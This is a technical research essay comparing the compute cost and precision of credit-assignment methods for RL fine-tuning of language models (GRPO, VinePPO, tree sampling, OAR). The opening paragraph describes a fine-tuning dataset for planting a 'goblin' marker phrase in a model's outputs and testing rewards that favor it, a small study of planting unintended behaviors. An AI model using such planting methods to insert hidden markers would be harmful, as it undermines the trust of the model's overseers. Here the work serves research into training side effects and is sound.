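Some materials for studying the goblin habit already exist. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a fine-tuning dataset built from 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Qwen3-4B answered them under instructions adapted from the Nerdy personality, plus an instruction to always include a goblin, and the researchers kept only the answers that did. Researchers could mix these answers with goblin-free ones to plant "goblin" as a marker. They could then compare broadcast and finer credit under a reward that doesn't depend on the word and under one that is higher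 when the word appears.

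## What credit precision costs in compute

Anyone who repeats a training run with only the credit scheme changed has to decide what to hold equal, because Monte Carlo credit needs many times as much generated text per update as broadcast credit. A developer could use the same computation for more rollouts instead. Zhang found no paper that systematically answers which use of a fixed amount of compute is better. Some arithmetic and a few published running times give a partial answer for incidental tokens.

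### Counting the extra text

The estimate below is simplified arithmetic. Suppose a method samples $K$ continuations at each of $T$ step boundaries in a rollout. A continuation is on average about half a response long, so each rollout needs another $KT/2$ responses' worth of text. For a neutral token at a point where half of all attempts succeed, this buys $K/2$ times the precision of broadcast credit, as derived earlier. Per sampled token, the precision relative to broadcast credit is therefore

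$$\frac{K/2}{1+KT/2} \;=\; \frac{K}{2+KT}$$

With nine continuations at each of 20 boundaries, a rollout needs 91 responses' worth of text instead of one. This cuts the variance of the average push on the token by a factor of 4.5, so the ratio of variance reduction to text is about 0.05. Plain GRPO could use the same text for 91 times as many rollouts, which would cut the variance by a factor of 91. The extra rollouts may also help GRPO separate useful tokens from useless ones, since it got better at this in Cheng and colleagues' audit as the number of rollouts grew.

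The ratio depends much more on the number of boundaries than on the number of continuations, and it stays below $1/T$ however large $K$ is. With 20 boundaries, it is 0.045 for one continuation and 0.049 for nine. With nine continuations but only five boundaries, it is 0.19.

The compute needed for continuations grows faster than the length of the response. If steps are 50 tokens long, a 500-token response has 10 boundaries and needs about 22,500 tokens of continuations. A 10,000-token response is 20 times longer, but it has 200 boundaries and needs about 9 million tokens of continuations, which is 400 times as many.

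Zhang conjectures that finer credit becomes the better use of compute as responses get longer. The opposite appears true for methods that sample separate continuations at every step, because longer responses usually have more steps to sample from. The conjecture could still hold for agents, because their natural steps are whole turns, and even a very long record may have only a few dozen turns.

The comparison also changes once the outcome is nearly settled, where finer credit has its clearest advantage. If $V$ is the chance of success at that point and $b$ the average for the prompt, Monte Carlo credit gives more precision per sampled token when

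$$\frac{V(1-V)+(V-b)^2}{2V(1-V)/K} \;>\; 1+\frac{KT}{2}$$

This happens when $V$ is above about 98.7% or below about 1.3%, given $b = 0.5$ and the same nine continuations and 20 boundaries. A redundant check after a correct solution often meets that condition, but an opening tic almost never does. Consistent with this, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the error in VinePPO's estimates shrank as a solution progressed, while the error of PPO's value network grew.

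### What the arithmetic leaves out

Extra rollouts take more compute than sampling alone because the model also trains on them, whereas VinePPO does not train on its continuations. If training on a response takes three times as much compute as sampling it, the ratio in the 20-boundary example rises from 0.05 to 0.19. The two methods use equal compute when training takes about 25 times as much as sampling.

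The formula also counts only newly written text. Before the model can continue from a boundary, it has to process everything before that boundary. Software can cache the result and reuse it for every continuation from that point. Without such a cache, Monte Carlo credit would take more compute than the formula implies.

A method does not have to test every boundary. If a researcher suspects one phrase and samples nine continuations immediately before and after it, $T$ is 2 and the ratio is 0.45, still below 1. However, the researcher also gets a direct estimate of the phrase's contribution, which a larger group does not provide.

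Precision per update still rises by a factor of $K/2$, however much text is generated. Updates have to happen one after another, but continuations can run in parallel, so a developer with idle hardware may care more about the number of updates than about the amount of text.

### Measured running times

VinePPO increases the time per training step much less than its token count suggests. For a solution of five to ten steps, like several of the paper's worked examples, the formula implies roughly 24 to 46 times as much text per rollout as PPO. On competition problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues recorded an average of 380 seconds per training step for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, against 80 for PPO on the same hardware, which is 4.8 times as long. For the 7-billion-parameter model, VinePPO took 583 seconds and PPO took 312, a factor of 1.9.

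The difference arises because sampling took up little of a PPO step. The 7B setup generated up to 30,000 tokens per second. At that speed, generating all 512 rollouts for a step at the maximum length of 1,024 tokens each would take about 18 of the PPO step's 312 seconds. Most of the remaining time presumably went to training, including training the value network, which VinePPO doesn't use. For a 7B model, that network and its optimizer also need 112 GB of memory.

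Response length had the expected effect. On grade-school problems, which have shorter solutions, VinePPO's steps with the 7B model were even faster than PPO's.

VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer steps with the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer with the larger, 7B model. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that it got there 3.0 and 1.51 times faster, respectively. The 7B figures are consistent, but for the smaller model, 9 times fewer steps that each take 4.75 times as long would make VinePPO only 1.9 times faster. Perhaps its early steps ran faster than its average, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

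Training also converged in less time when Kazemnejad and colleagues raised the number of continuations from one to three and then to nine, even though each step took longer. This makes sense if much of a step's time is fixed, because extra continuations then add precision without repeating the fixed part.

These timings compare VinePPO only with PPO. GRPO has no value network to train, so its steps should be shorter than PPO's, and VinePPO's advantage over GRPO could be smaller or absent.

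*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) compares VinePPO with Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant with broadcast credit, by training a 1.5B Qwen model to find paths through graphs. VinePPO's published code, run with three continuations per boundary, took roughly five times as long per update as it would have without them. On an easy version of the task, where the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time, VinePPO converged in fewer updates than Dr. GRPO. To save time overall, it would have had to converge in less than about a fifth as many.

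The next table shows the theoretical gain in precision, $K/2$, divided by the measured slowdown. This comparison assumes that the time for extra rollouts would grow in proportion to their number.

| Run | Gain in precision | Slowdown per update | Precision per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B model, $K=9$ | 4.5 | 4.75, against PPO | 0.95 |
| 7B model, $K=9$ | 4.5 | 1.87, against PPO | 2.4 |
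| 1.5B model, $K=3$ | 1.5 | About 5, against Dr. GRPO | 0.3 |

A value above 1 means that Monte Carlo credit takes less time to suppress the noise on a neutral token than extra rollouts would. Only the 7B run is above 1, and it might not be if the comparison were with GRPO, which has no value network to train. If training the value network took half of PPO's step time, for example, the 2.4 would fall to 1.2. All three values are far above 0.05, however, so for short solutions the token count greatly overstates the time Monte Carlo credit takes.

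Prakash and Buvanesh also found a case where sampling more continuations did not help. On a harder version of the graph task, every continuation failed, so the estimated success rate was zero before and after each step and VinePPO had no credit to assign. Training VinePPO about five times as long as Dr. GRPO did not help either. Plain Dr. GRPO did learn the task once they mixed in easier graphs. The credit in the failed runs had no noise, but low variance on incidental tokens does little good when the useful tokens get no credit either.

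### Longer segments and shared text

The simplest way to reduce compute is to use fewer, longer segments, such as Singh and colleagues' six per response. But a tic is then more likely to share a segment with a useful step and get the same credit.

Another approach is to reuse the continuations. In tree-structured sampling, several responses share an opening and then branch, sometimes repeatedly. Each complete response can serve as a training rollout and as evidence about the text it shares with others. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) adopted a tree for long reasoning because generating separate continuations took too much compute. It divides responses into segments with the same number of tokens.

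*R²-Searcher* (2026), which trains search agents, gives a formula for the compute saved by branching. If a task has $D$ steps and branches start at random steps, finishing a branch takes on average $(D-1)/2D$ of the compute of a full rollout, which is just under half for long tasks. Starting two branches from every initial rollout would then yield three complete rollouts for about the compute of two, which matches the paper's own estimate of about 1.5 times as many rollouts for the same budget. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) also notes that token use grows more slowly than the number of complete paths.

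Sampling responses as a tree can reduce the compute needed for both broadcast-style sampling and finer credit. Suppose each response has three equal segments and the tree branches four ways at the start of each segment. The tree then contains 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 segments, which is as much text as 28 separate responses, but it ends in 64 complete responses. If nothing in the text affects success, the noise on a neutral token depends on the number of outcomes, which is 64 for the tree and 28 for plain sampling. Comparing each segment with an average of only four siblings, itself included, loses a quarter of the benefit, but the tree still has about 1.8 times the precision of plain GRPO for the same amount of sampled text. Training software may have to process all 64 responses in full, which would offset some of the saving.

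The advantage is smaller when the segments do affect success. All 64 responses start with one of four openings. If the best opening happens to contain a tic, the 16 responses that continue from it show that the opening is good, and the tic gets the credit. Adding branches below that point makes the estimate more certain, but only more independent openings can separate the tic from the useful text.

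*TreeAdv* (2026) tested this balance by dividing 16 complete responses per question among one, two or four trees. On an instruction-tuned model, one tree gave the best and most stable accuracy. On a base model, a single tree stopped improving early and four trees did best. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for agents. Branching much more often than the task has steps brought diminishing returns, and using too few trees hurt performance because the samples were less varied. Both experiments measured task performance, so the tree setup that gives the best accuracy may not be the best for limiting drift in neutral phrases.

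*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) challenges the idea that extra rollouts can replace continuations. It samples several final answers for each stretch of reasoning and argues that this reduces noise that more independent reasoning samples would leave in place. This is true of the credit for a single stretch of reasoning, which, with only one answer, depends on one success or failure however many other rollouts are in the group. But a training update adds up the credit from all the rollouts, so the noise on a phrase that many of them contain averages out. Labeling one occurrence of a phrase therefore requires continuations, but more rollouts can reduce drift.

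That method uses little extra compute because it branches only where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. If the answer is a tenth of the response, sampling three extra answers adds 30% more text. But all of the reasoning gets the same credit, including any tics in it.

A tree also does not guarantee finer credit. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses a scoring model to choose which partial responses to continue, then gives every resulting rollout an ordinary GRPO advantage. It acknowledges that choosing this way biases the sample. If the model scores one of two equally good phrases higher, that phrase will appear in more rollouts, which could push its probability consistently in one direction, much as unequal token weights do.

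To isolate the effect of the credit, a study has to keep the trees and change only the advantage, as *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) did. With uniform GRPO-style credit on the same kind of trees, the model still beat most of the other methods tested, so part of the gain did not depend on finer credit. Credit derived from the branches produced more correct answers and more frequent tool use than uniform credit.

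### Scores that need no continuations

Token weighting needs no extra sampling. Weighting by entropy adds almost no compute because the model already computes the probabilities used to calculate entropy. The two versions of OAR, from *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, need more compute. The perturbation version needs an extra forward pass for every token in the response, and the gradient version needs one backward pass for the whole response.

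The researchers timed the update phase and divided by the number of tokens. The gradient version took 1.4 times as long as GRPO. The perturbation version took 4.2 times as long as GRPO when the software processed the masked copies together, and 18.7 times as long when it processed them one by one. The timing appears to exclude rollout generation, so a complete training step should slow down less. Even so, the paper describes the gradient version's overhead as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a 40% increase in update time.

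The perturbation version took three times the update time of the gradient version but was only slightly more accurate. Averaged over the paper's benchmarks, the gradient version scored 53.2%, 59.2% and 49.2% on the three models, and the perturbation version scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher.

The effect on incidental tokens depends on the weights they receive. A weight of $w$ multiplies the variance by $w^2$, so a method that uses $c$ times the compute reduces noise on neutral tokens more than extra rollouts would only if it gives those tokens weights below $1/\sqrt{c}$. That threshold is 0.85 for the gradient version and 0.49 for the perturbation version, assuming the update accounts for all the compute. OAR's paper contains a proof that noise nearly vanishes on tokens with a score of zero, but filler can score above zero because masking it may disturb the model. Before rescaling, OAR's weights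 go up to 3, so a neutral token with a top score would have nine times the variance it has under GRPO. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

| Method | Extra sampling | Extra passes | Reported overhead | Precision on incidental tokens measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with larger groups | Complete rollouts | Training on each rollout | Depends on group size | No |
| VinePPO, $K=9$ | Nine continuations per boundary | None, and no value network | 4.8 and 1.9 times PPO's time per step | No, only the error of value estimates |
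| VinePPO, $K=3$ | Three continuations per boundary | None | About 5 times the time per update | No |
| Tree sampling | Branches with shared openings | None for credit | About 1.5 times as many rollouts per budget | No such test found |
| OAR, gradient version | None | One backward pass per response | 1.4 times GRPO's update time | No, only recall of causal tokens |
| OAR, perturbation version | None | One forward pass per token | 4.2 times, or 18.7 without batching | No, only recall of causal tokens |
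| Entropy weighting | None | None | Close to zero by design | No, only recall of causal tokens |

The last column means that every figure here for precision on neutral tokens is theoretical. Measuring that precision would take fairly little compute for methods that score each token. A researcher could plant a neutral marker, run the method on a few thousand rollouts without training, and calculate the variance of the credit the marker receives.

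### Equal steps and equal compute

Comparisons at equal numbers of updates favor methods that use a lot of compute per update, as Singh and colleagues' results for their small model showed. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave every method the same 64 training rollouts per question. This fairly matches the data each model learns from, but it doesn't count the compute used to generate the continuations.

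Other ways of matching compute have similar gaps. TreeAdv gives every arrangement the same budget of 16 complete responses, but with the base model, splitting them among more trees used more tokens. The four-tree setting scored best and also used the most tokens. Matching tokens is not enough either, since sampling a token takes less compute than sampling it and training on it. Running time includes all of this work but also depends on the hardware, the response length and how well the developers optimized each method.

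For incidental content, the result can depend on how the baseline uses its extra compute. In the 20-boundary example, Monte Carlo credit uses as much text per update as 91 ordinary updates. If plain GRPO uses the same total amount of text in larger groups, with the same number of updates, a neutral marker will typically drift about 4.5 times less than under Monte Carlo credit. If it instead uses that text to make 91 times as many updates, with small groups and the same learning rate, the marker will drift about 20 times further than under Monte Carlo credit.

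A fair comparison therefore has to report accuracy and marker drift against several measures of cost:

- the number of updates
- all generated tokens, including discarded continuations
- the tokens used for training and any extra passes for scoring
- running time and memory on stated hardware

Researchers should give the broadcast baseline the same compute as the finer-credit method and tune its group size and learning rate for that budget. They should also compare drift at equal accuracy, as in the planted-marker experiment.

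Few published comparisons come close to this. In Zhang's audit of 42 papers on credit assignment, 40 included a matched rollout-level baseline, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget. Twenty-one quantified the overhead of their credit method, and 10 repeated the training run to measure how much the results varied. The 42 papers were not a random sample, so the shares may differ in the wider literature.
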